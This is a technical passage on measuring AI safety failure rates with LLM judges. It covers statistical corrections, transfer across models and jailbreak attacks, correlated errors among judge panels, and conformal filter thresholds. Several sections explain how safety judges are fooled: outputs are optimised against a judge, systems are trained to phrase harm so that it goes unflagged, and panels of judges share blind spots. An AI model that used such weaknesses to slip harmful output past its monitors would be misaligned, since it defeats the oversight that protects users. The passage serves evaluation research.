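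Song and colleagues recommend cross-fitting when independence can't be verified. This works if the evaluator trains the judge from scratch, but not if the doubt is about a language model's original training data, because the judges for every fold start from the same model. If that model has memorised the labels, it has memorised those in the held-out fold too.

One way to check for a leak is to give the judge the opening of a benchmark response and have it continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. A judge that fails this test may still have been trained on the text, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

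A more direct test compares the judge's error rate on the old labels with its error rate on a small fresh sample. The fresh outputs should come from the same pool as the old ones, and the raters should use the same rubric. Otherwise, a difference could reflect a change in the system or the raters instead of a leak. The evaluator should also compare false flags and misses separately, because a leak that hides mainly false flags biases the failure rate the most.

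In the worked example, 200 fresh labels would almost always reveal that a judge had memorised the whole sample, because it would make no errors on the 1,000 old outputs and about nine on the 200 new ones. But if it had memorised the correct labels for half of the outputs it would otherwise get wrong, its error rate would be 2.2% on the old outputs and 4.3% on the new ones, and a standard one-sided test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 800 fresh labels.

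That many fresh labels could correct the judge on their own. A small fresh sample can therefore rule out a badly contaminated set of labels, but a clean result is not enough to approve one. If an evaluator can't trace a judge's history, the safest course is to generate new outputs, have people label them privately after the judge's release, and base the correction only on those labels.

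## Applying a checked judge to new models and attacks

A judge's error rates are measured on a particular set of human-labelled outputs. Evaluators often want to reuse those rates for a new model, or for the same model under attack, because new labels would cost as much as the old ones did. Whether the rates can be reused depends on what has changed and how the evaluators correct for the judge's errors.

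### When only the failure rate changes

Suppose a new version of the chat system in the worked example fails 15% of the time instead of 5%. The judge still catches 90% of the harmful outputs and passes 96% of the harmless ones. In a pool of 10,000 new outputs, it flags 1,350 of the 1,500 harmful ones and 340 of the 8,500 harmless ones, so the raw judge rate is 16.9%. The evaluator corrects this rate with the 1,000 labels from the old version.

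| Method | What must be the same for both versions | Estimate (true rate 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old human labels alone | Failure rate | 5.0% |
| PPI++ with weight 0.49 | Failure rate minus 0.49 times the flag rate | 9.2% |
| Conditional calibration | Share of harmful outputs among those flagged and among those passed | 9.6% |
| PPI | Judge's average error | 13.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 15.0% |

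Lee and colleagues set out these conditions for every method in the table except PPI++. Conditional calibration assumes that 54% of flagged outputs and 0.5% of passed ones are harmful, as in the old sample, but both shares rise when harm becomes more common. PPI fails because the judge's average error also depends on the failure rate. With the new version, the judge has fewer harmless outputs to flag wrongly and more harmful ones to miss, so its average error falls from 3.3 points to 1.9, but PPI still subtracts the old 3.3.

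PPI captures only a fraction J of any change in the failure rate (86% here). PPI++ captures its weight times J, or 42%. Rogan–Gladen captures the whole change because its weight is 1/J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using PPI++ with another system's labels requires setting its weight to 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the only estimator in the table that stays correct here, although it is the least precise when the population hasn't changed.

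The Rogan–Gladen correction stays correct only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are stable. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets of outputs. But a judge's sensitivity is an average over many kinds of harmful output, and the mix can change. In the earlier breakdown, the judge caught every violent threat but only 75% of the dangerous financial advice. If all the additional harm in the new version is financial advice, sensitivity falls to 80%, and Rogan–Gladen gives 13.3% instead of 15%.

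Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length, style or type of a response could break their assumption in this way. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining them. This accounts for a change in the mix of groups, but not for a judge that has become less accurate within a group.

### Human labels on four attacked models

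*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, tests how well AI judges work across different models and attacks. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier that Gao also tested.

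People rated 1,437 of the responses (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, though the paper reverses the percentages. For the main results, the researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, 2,746 in all. Guessing would be right half the time on this set. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

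Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm:

- **Model:** When the attacker simply asked, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% accurate on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With about 137 responses per combination, this gap is only about two standard errors, and the paper chose it as a striking example. On average, smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge.
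- **Attack:** For Llama's responses, the chance that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. A different cut-off can't fix a judge whose scores barely separate the two groups.
- **Harm:** Accuracy differed between harm categories and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy on them.

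These figures need a large caveat because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Every harmless response in the set was therefore one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and the set left out the many plain refusals it had not flagged. A judge identical to StrongREJECT would flag everything in the balanced set and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was elsewhere.

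Judges that share only some of StrongREJECT's errors also look worse on such a set. Suppose the judge in the worked example does the screening, and a second judge has the same overall accuracy of 95.7%. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false flags and catches 96% of the harmful outputs the first judge flagged, it is only 73% accurate on a balanced set of flagged outputs. By comparison, the HarmBench classifier was about 90% accurate in Gao's study. Gao cites the low accuracies in *A Coin Flip for Safety* but does not discuss the screening.

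Some of the disagreement may also come from the rubric. The raters counted partial compliance and instructions that would not work in practice as harmful, and the judges' developers may have defined "harmful" differently.

The screening matters less for claims about attack success, because a success rate counts only flagged responses. If most flagged responses are harmless, the rate is far too high even when the judge labels every refusal correctly. The 78% figure is not an estimate for any particular attack, because some attacks supplied more of the labelled responses than others.

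Other studies also suggest that a judge's errors depend on the system it evaluates. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, a GPT judge had especially low agreement with people on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for the same attacks on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that rewriting responses in other styles changed the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A language model did the rewriting and kept the meaning of each response, so that the original safety labels would still apply. Before switching to a new model, an evaluator can run a similar test by rewriting the old labelled outputs in that model's style. Someone should check a few of the rewrites, because a softened response may no longer be harmful.

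### How a judge can rank two systems wrongly

Suppose two systems both fail 5% of the time. On the first, the judge makes its usual errors, including wrongly flagging 4% of harmless outputs. The second writes plainer answers, so the judge wrongly flags only 2% of its harmless outputs. The raw failure rates from the judge are then 8.3% and 6.4%, which makes the second system look safer.

Correcting both systems' failure rates with the judge's error rates on the first system makes the comparison worse. The Rogan–Gladen estimates are 5.0% and 2.8%, so the false gap grows from 1.9 points to 2.2. With 10,000 outputs from each system, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 points and excludes the true value of zero. If the second system actually failed 6% of the time, its estimate would be 3.8%, and it would still appear safer than the first system despite being less safe.

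Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact formula for the raw rates:

measured difference − true difference = average error on the first system − average error on the second.

Here the average errors are 3.3 and 1.4 points, which gives the false gap of 1.9.

Crayton measured this distortion by asking six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then giving them different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer counted unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, some of that range is chance. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one by the scorer's labels, but 2.3 points more by those of the reference rater, which was itself a language model. The direction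 of the difference was the same under both sets of labels in all three comparisons tested.

Fiedler found a reversal when two AI judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. The questions had known correct answers, so the true difference in accuracy was known. The table shows Gemma 3's lead in percentage points.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
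| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from one model | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the error about 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4 31B, and the intervals excluded zero. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the systems, and J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers. With separate error rates, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ gave the correct direction, but it overstated the lead. A weak judge does not by itself bias PPI++, so the lead may have been overstated because the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma 3.

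Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems, with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both systems, but a small one is not enough to justify it. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, although the models were almost equal. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it can also stay the same while the judge's errors change. If specificity rises from 96% to 98% and sensitivity falls from 90% to 88%, J is still 0.86, but at a true failure rate of 5%, the judge's uncorrected rate drops from 8.3% to 6.3%. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

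#### Judges from the same model family

One reason for unequal errors could be that a judge favours outputs from its own model family, perhaps because it rates their style highly or misses mistakes it would also make. Crayton lists self-preference among the documented biases of AI judges. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in 2023 but had too little data to reach a conclusion.

In a safety evaluation, this bias would probably make the judge miss more harmful outputs from its own model family. For example, a judge might catch 90% of a rival's harmful outputs but only 70% of its own family's, and wrongly flag 4% of harmless outputs from both. If a system from each family had a true failure rate of 5%, the judge would flag 8.3% of the rival system's outputs and 7.3% of the related system's. A lower flag rate could also mean that the related models are safer, so the evaluator has to use human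 labels to compare the judge's error rates on each family.

A judge's model family also doesn't reliably predict which way the judge will err. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model by nearly as much as the Mistral judge did. Choosing a judge from an unrelated family is a sensible precaution, but doesn't replace measuring the judge's errors on each system.

### Outputs that someone has optimised against the judge

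A judge's errors are much more common among outputs selected for their scores. Suppose an attacker makes up to 100 attempts at each request and stops at the first response that the judge flags as harmful. Each response has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, and the judge from the worked example makes independent errors on them. The judge will flag a response for 99% of requests, so the attacker would report a 99% success rate. But only 10% of the flagged responses will be harmful, so the selected response is harmful for only about one request in ten.

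*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports this pattern in one comparison. An attack based on repeated sampling had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Having people read the selected responses is a more direct solution and takes only 100 labels for 100 requests.

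Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against comparing an attack that gets many attempts with one that gets a single attempt. In their example, even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate would be 39% of requests after 100 attempts and 0.5% after one. They also distinguish between using the same judge to pick the best response and score it, and using a separate model to pick it. With a separate model, the judge's false flags don't affect which response gets scored, although the two models may still make the same mistakes.

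Developers can cause the opposite error by training a system to avoid the judge's flags. The system might become harmless, or it might learn to phrase harm in ways the judge misses. If the true failure rate stayed at 5% but the judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 30%, the raw judge rate would fall from 8.3% to 5.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would then estimate a failure rate of 1.5%, which would look like a 70% reduction in harm. Only human labels on outputs the judge passed would reveal the missed harm.

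*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge's calibration still holds on a new system. The evaluator labels a small sample from each new system and checks whether the average difference between the reference labels and the recalibrated judge scores is still zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates the judge or declines to report an absolute score. In the paper's experiment, a calibration learned on one system worked for a copy of it, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. For a system instructed to be unhelpful, the scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment did not test whether the calibrated scores match human judgement.

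### An audit of moving recalibration between tasks

Judges that report probabilities raise a similar problem, because a recalibration learned from labels on one task may not hold for another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 judges that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The tests covered 1,176 transfers between eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation.

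The table shows how often recalibration made the judge's probabilities less accurate in the 448 transfers of the main experiment. Temperature scaling adjusts one number, which controls how extreme the probabilities are, while Platt scaling also shifts them all up or down.

| Method | Labels from another domain | 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

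Afrin and Shihab's main comparison, 34% against 9%, uses figures from different methods. With temperature scaling, new labels made only a small difference, and the two intervals overlap widely. New labels helped Platt scaling much more, perhaps because its extra parameter is fitted to the rate of correct answers in the old domain.

The difference between two domains in the share of correct answers was a poor predictor of these failures. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new ones did not help, because the questions in different domains had so little in common that almost no old examples were similar enough to be given more weight.

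Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee accurate probabilities in a new domain without labels or further assumptions. Two new domains could have identical outputs and judge scores, even though the true probability of a correct answer is 25% in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give the same probability for both, so it will be wrong by at least 25 points for one of them.

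The proof also applies to safety evaluation, but the percentages may differ there. They were measured on domains with only 40 questions each, where rules or automated checks supplied the labels instead of people. Attacks could also change a judge's behaviour in ways that switching from mathematics to summarisation does not.

### When to label a fresh sample

Reusing old human labels is most defensible when an evaluator tracks one system on similar prompts and has reason to think that only the rate of harmful responses has changed. The Rogan–Gladen correction is appropriate in that case. Evaluators need new human labels when they test a new model family, attack, language or response style, or a system that developers trained or selected using the judge's scores. They also need new labels when the gap between the systems they are comparing is no larger than a plausible difference in the judge's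 error rates on those systems.

A small fresh sample is more useful for correcting the new estimate than for deciding whether the old error rates still apply. For the second system above, whose false-flag rate was 2% instead of 4%, a standard test with 200 new labels would miss the change in the judge's average error about two times in three. An evaluator who missed the change and reused the old labels would report a failure rate of 2.8%, with an interval of about 1.3% to 4.3%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. PPI++ with the same 200 new labels would typically give a wider interval, about 3% to 7%, but one centred on the true rate.

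Teams that release updates on the judge's verdict alone also need to keep collecting human labels. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies product changes that a team ships without a user experiment because their automated scores are good. Without experiments, the team no longer collects the outcomes that would show the scores had become unreliable. Schultzberg proposes running an experiment anyway on a random share of the changes that would have shipped without one. A safety team can do the same by having people label a random sample of outputs from every release, including releases that the judge rates as safe.

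## Combining several judges when human labels are scarce

Collecting human labels for every new model, attack and release soon becomes expensive. One alternative is to run several judges on the same outputs and use their agreement in place of human labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, labels a response unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes using the majority vote of eleven language models to approximate the true labels.

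If the judges make different mistakes, the others can outvote whichever one is wrong. This depends on conditional independence, meaning that among outputs with the same reference label, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The judges' verdicts can still be correlated across all outputs, since any useful judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones.

### What a majority vote gains

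Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two judges err on the same output, which is 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the judges are identical, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Now suppose that 5% of outputs mislead all three judges, and that each judge's remaining errors are independent. The majority is wrong on 5.8% of outputs. Adding judges that are misled by the same outputs can't bring this below 5%. A majority vote of nine such judges would still be wrong on 5.0% of outputs, compared with 0.09% if all their errors were independent.

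Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable, because the judges agree more often. The three judges are unanimous on 73% of outputs if their errors are independent, and on 86% in the intermediate case. But the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong rises from about 1 in 730 to about 1 in 17.

For the same reason, agreement with the majority is a poor measure of a judge's quality. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* uses it to estimate each model's skill, and several models score above 0.98 on one task. But a judge that makes all the common mistakes would score highest, and being right when the others were wrong would lower a judge's score.

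### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, even if some are much more accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed the method for errors in patient records, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for language models that have different error patterns. For harmful and harmless labels, it works as follows:

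1. Guess the label of each output, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each output is harmful, given the judges' verdicts on it.
4. Recalculate the failure rate and the judges' error rates, counting an output with a 70% probability of harm as 0.7 harmful outputs and 0.3 harmless ones.
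5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 starts from the odds of harm before any verdict, *x*/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the estimated failure rate. It multiplies these odds by sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for each judge that flags the output, and by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for each judge that passes it. With three judges like the one in the worked example, each flag multiplies the odds by 22.5 and each pass by about 0.10. The probability that an output is harmful is then 1.3% with one flag, 74% with two, and 99.8% with three.

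Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if the judges' errors are independent. If the second and third judges were copies of the first, their flags would add no information, and an output flagged by all three would have the same 54% probability of harm as an output flagged by one.

### How the method works without human labels

Under conditional independence, the true label is the only thing that links the judges' verdicts. How often two judges flag the same outputs, beyond what chance would produce, therefore shows how accurate they are. For any two judges,

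covariance of their verdicts = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × *x*(1 − *x*),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the two judges' values of Youden's J. Three judges provide three of these covariances, which are enough to compare the judges' accuracy. The pattern of verdicts across all three judges together then determines the failure rate, as Hanada and Futami (2026) explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*.

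One or two judges are usually not enough because there are more unknowns than independent frequencies to estimate them from. One judge provides a single flag rate, but there are three unknowns: the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Two judges provide three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, which provide seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

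The evaluator needs one more assumption, because the verdicts would look the same if "harmful" and "harmless" were swapped and every judge were worse than chance. It is enough to assume that one particular judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones.

Two judges can be enough if the evaluator splits the outputs into two groups with different failure rates, and each judge has the same error rates in both groups. Ordinary prompts and jailbreak attempts would probably have different failure rates, but judges' error rates also tend to change under attack.

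With three judges, some choice of values for the seven unknowns will usually reproduce the seven frequencies exactly, even when the judges' errors are not independent. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence of independence.

### High confidence in a shared mistake

The table below applies the method to three judges, each with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity, like the judge in the worked example. The true failure rate is 5%. In the middle column, all three judges wrongly flag the same 2% of harmless outputs, perhaps answers to chemistry homework, and their other errors are independent.

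| | Independent errors | Half of false flags shared | Identical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from majority vote | 5.3% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Failure rate from Dawid–Skene | 5.0% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| Dawid–Skene probability of harm after three flags | 99.8% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Actual share of harmful outputs among those with three flags | 99.8% | 66% | 54% |

Dawid–Skene recovers the true failure rate without human labels when the judges' errors are independent, but when the judges share false flags, it attributes the extra agreement to accuracy. In the middle column, it overestimates each judge's specificity (at 97.9%) and sensitivity (at 93%). In a pool of 10,000 outputs, all three judges would flag about 555. About 190 of those would be harmless, but the fitted model implies fewer than one. The 95% interval for the failure rate would be 6.8% plus or minus about half a percentage point,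 which would exclude the true rate.

When three judges always give the same verdicts, no method can determine from those verdicts alone whether the judges are all correct or all make the same mistakes. The same limit applies to a single judge.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily make the combined label more accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs cases in which every judge is better than chance, but methods that assume independence still get a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges vote. This happens because the judges sometimes lean towards the wrong answer together, and these methods treat that agreement as decisive evidence.

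Balasubramanian and colleagues propose a method that models how pairs of judges vote together. *CARE* (2026) instead models hidden influences on several judges at once, such as a response's length or style. Both papers report better results than standard methods on tests that include toxicity. But these methods must assume a form for the judges' shared errors, and an evaluator needs some true labels to check that assumption.

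### Evidence that language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

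Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 130 models and a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers warn that this trend could undermine panels of AI judges.

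These were mostly tests of answering questions. Later studies measured judges directly and expressed the result as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors),

where *k* is the number of judges. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. It does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

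| Task | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 models from 7 families | 2.2 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 32 models | 1.7 |
| Choosing between two responses, safety dataset | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 2.9 |
| Choosing between two responses, safety dataset | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 |

The first row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, Dawid–Skene on 70.7% and the best single judge on 71.8%. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

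Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, obtained the toxicity result from 1,000 comments with at least 50 human ratings each. They sampled equally from five levels of toxicity, so contested comments are more common in the set than in ordinary traffic. Kohli's items were often contested too, since at least 80% of the human raters agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. Both figures may differ from those for a chatbot's everyday outputs.

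The two safety rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which used preference labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The errors of the three leading models had an average correlation of 0.60, even though the models came from different companies. Their majority vote was right on 68% of 300 pairs, slightly below the individual models' average of 71%. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 2.0 to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%.

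Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as making the same mistake. Difficult items could also cause shared errors, but adjusting for difficulty only lowered the average correlation between leading models in the safety dataset from 0.42 to 0.38. Shared errors affect a majority vote in the same way whether they come from difficult outputs or similar training.

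In the middle column of the earlier table, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.44, so the overconfidence in that example does not require an unusually large amount of shared error.

### Correcting the panel as if it were one judge

An evaluator can still benefit from a panel by treating its combined verdict as a single proxy label. The evaluator fixes a rule, such as flagging an output when two of three judges flag it, and applies it to the pool and to a random human-labelled sample. PPI++ then corrects the panel's flag rate by comparing the combined verdicts with the human labels, so the correction works whether the judges erred separately or together.

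With 1,000 human labels and a pool of 10,000, the corrected estimate averages 5% for each of the three panels in the table. The standard error is 0.30 points if the judges' errors are independent, 0.43 if they share half of their false flags, and 0.53 if their errors are identical, the same as for one judge. Shared errors therefore make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In the middle case, 1,000 human labels would give the same precision as about 2,560 without a judge, compared with about 1,720 for a single judge. With only 200 human labels, this panel would still reduce the standard error from about 1.5 points to 0.9.

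The Rogan–Gladen estimator and the pass-or-fail test of Feng and colleagues also need only the panel's own sensitivity and specificity. Hanada and Futami prove that the average of individually corrected verdicts is unbiased if the evaluator knows each judge's error rates, even if the judges are not independent. Their method needs independence only when it has to estimate the error rates without true labels.

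The other conditions for a valid correction still apply, so the evaluator must not use the checking labels to choose the judges, their weights or the number of votes needed. Dawid–Skene can supply the combined verdict because it uses no human labels. Li, Yu and Li found that swapping one or two of the most accurate judges for less accurate but more varied ones could raise a panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

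A simple majority vote is a reasonable default. For each of eight factuality datasets, Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among four voting rules, and they chose the simple majority every time.

The evaluator should also calculate uncertainty from the number of outputs, not the number of votes. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 items from one category and compared two sets of responses using ten judges. When they treated each of the 1,000 votes as a separate observation, the difference was statistically significant in 79% of draws, compared with 52% when they treated each of the 100 items as one observation.

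### What a small human sample shows about shared errors

Judges can agree with each other because they make the same errors, so agreement alone doesn't show that their labels are accurate. Comparing their labels with human labels can reveal these shared errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus.

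People can check for shared false flags by labeling a random sample of the outputs that every judge flags. In the middle column of the earlier table, a third of these outputs are harmless. A sample of ten would have a 98% chance of including at least one harmless output, whereas the Dawid–Skene probabilities imply a chance of less than 1%. Ten labels can therefore show that the method is overconfident, though they are too few to correct the failure rate.

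A larger sample can show how the chance of harm varies with the number of flags. In the same example, 91% of outputs with two flags are harmful, but only 66% of those with three. The shared false flags always come from all three judges, so they all fall in the three-flag group. An evaluator who assumed that more flags always meant a higher chance of harm would rank these two groups in the wrong order.

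Measuring the correlation between judges' errors takes more labels when the judges rarely err. Kohli found that the number of effective votes settled after about 200 items, but each judge was wrong on roughly a third of them. A judge that mislabels 4.3% of outputs would make only about nine errors in a random sample of 200, and would need about 1,500 outputs to make as many errors as each of Kohli's judges made in 200.

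Harmful outputs that every judge misses are the hardest errors to find. Suppose the three judges all miss the same 25 of the 500 harmful outputs in a pool of 10,000. Those 25 are among about 8,750 outputs that every judge passes, so people who label a random 100 of the passed outputs have about a 25% chance of finding any of the 25.

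## Setting a filter threshold with a proxy score

An evaluation measures how often a system produces harmful outputs, while a filter limits how many reach users by withholding every output that a judge scores above a cut-off. The judge in the worked example would withhold 8.3% of outputs if used as a filter, and the harmful outputs it let through would make up 0.5% of all outputs. If the judge returns scores, the evaluator can move the cut-off to withhold more or fewer outputs.

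An evaluator can't tell from the score alone where the cut-off should be. Chen and colleagues note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research. Conformal methods set the cut-off using a sample of outputs labelled by people. The evaluator picks the loosest cut-off that keeps harm in the sample below a limit, by a large enough margin to give a guarantee for future outputs.

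### A cut-off for yes-or-no labels

Cheung and colleagues use a simple rule of this kind for reasoning steps, and it works equally well for harmful outputs. The evaluator picks the loosest cut-off for which

(1 + harmful outputs released in the labelled sample) / (1 + size of the labelled sample) ≤ limit.

The 1 added to the numerator covers the case where the next output is harmful and gets through. Suppose the limit on harmful releases is 1% of all outputs. With 1,000 labelled outputs, the rule allows nine harmful releases in the sample. The judge's current cut-off releases five, so the evaluator could loosen it as long as the total stays at nine or fewer.

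This guarantee holds on average over many possible labelled samples. In about 46% of them, the chosen cut-off would release slightly more than 1%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a particular cut-off releases no more than 1% can allow only four harmful releases in the sample, so would have to tighten the current one.

Even if the filter releases no harmful outputs in the sample, a 1% limit requires at least 99 labels for the average guarantee and 299 for 95% confidence. Both guarantees count a withheld output as harmless, so if the filter withholds half of all outputs, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of the outputs users see to be harmful.

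### Averaging the worst cases

Yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a mild insult from a death threat. People can rate severity from 0 to 1 instead, but a few severe outputs barely change the average rating when thousands of others are harmless. Chen and colleagues limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) rather than the overall average. CVaR is a measure from finance that averages only the worst cases. At a level of 90%, it averages the worst 10% of ratings.

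Suppose people rate ten outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.16, while CVaR at the 80% level is the average of the two worst, which is 0.6. The 80th percentile is only 0.2. If people had rated the worst output 1.0 instead of 0.8, the percentile would stay at 0.2 but CVaR would rise to 0.7.

CVaR adds little when labels are yes or no. At a failure rate of 5%, the worst 10% of outputs include every failure, so CVaR is 0.5, which is just the failure rate multiplied by ten.

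### Conformal tail risk control

The method of Chen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and generate several candidate responses to each.
2. Have people rate every candidate, and have the judge score it.
3. For each possible cut-off, keep the candidates that score below it.
4. For each prompt, take the worst human rating among the kept candidates. If there are none, the system would decline to answer, so use zero.
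5. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across all prompts, and add a margin for chance to get an upper bound.
6. Start with the strictest cut-off and loosen it step by step. Stop before the first cut-off whose bound exceeds the limit.

Because step 4 uses the worst rating, the guarantee holds for any kept candidate the system returns, such as the most informative one.

For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors. For CVaR at level β with *n* prompts,

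standard error = standard deviation of max(worst rating, β-quantile) / [(1 − β) × √*n*],

where the β-quantile is the rating that separates the worst cases from the rest.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 prompts, people rate each response either 0.1 or 0.5, and every prompt has at least one response below each cut-off. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 90% level is the average over the worst 100 prompts.

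| Cut-off | Prompts with a kept response rated 0.5 | Estimated CVaR | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

If the limit is 0.30, the evaluator chooses a cut-off of 0.2. The estimate at a cut-off of 0.3 is also below the limit, but its upper bound is not.

Checking several cut-offs doesn't require a wider margin. Raising the cut-off loosens the filter and can only add responses, so the true risk never falls. To end up with an unsafe cut-off, the evaluator would have to accept the strictest unsafe one on the way. That happens only if the bound is too low at that one cut-off, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

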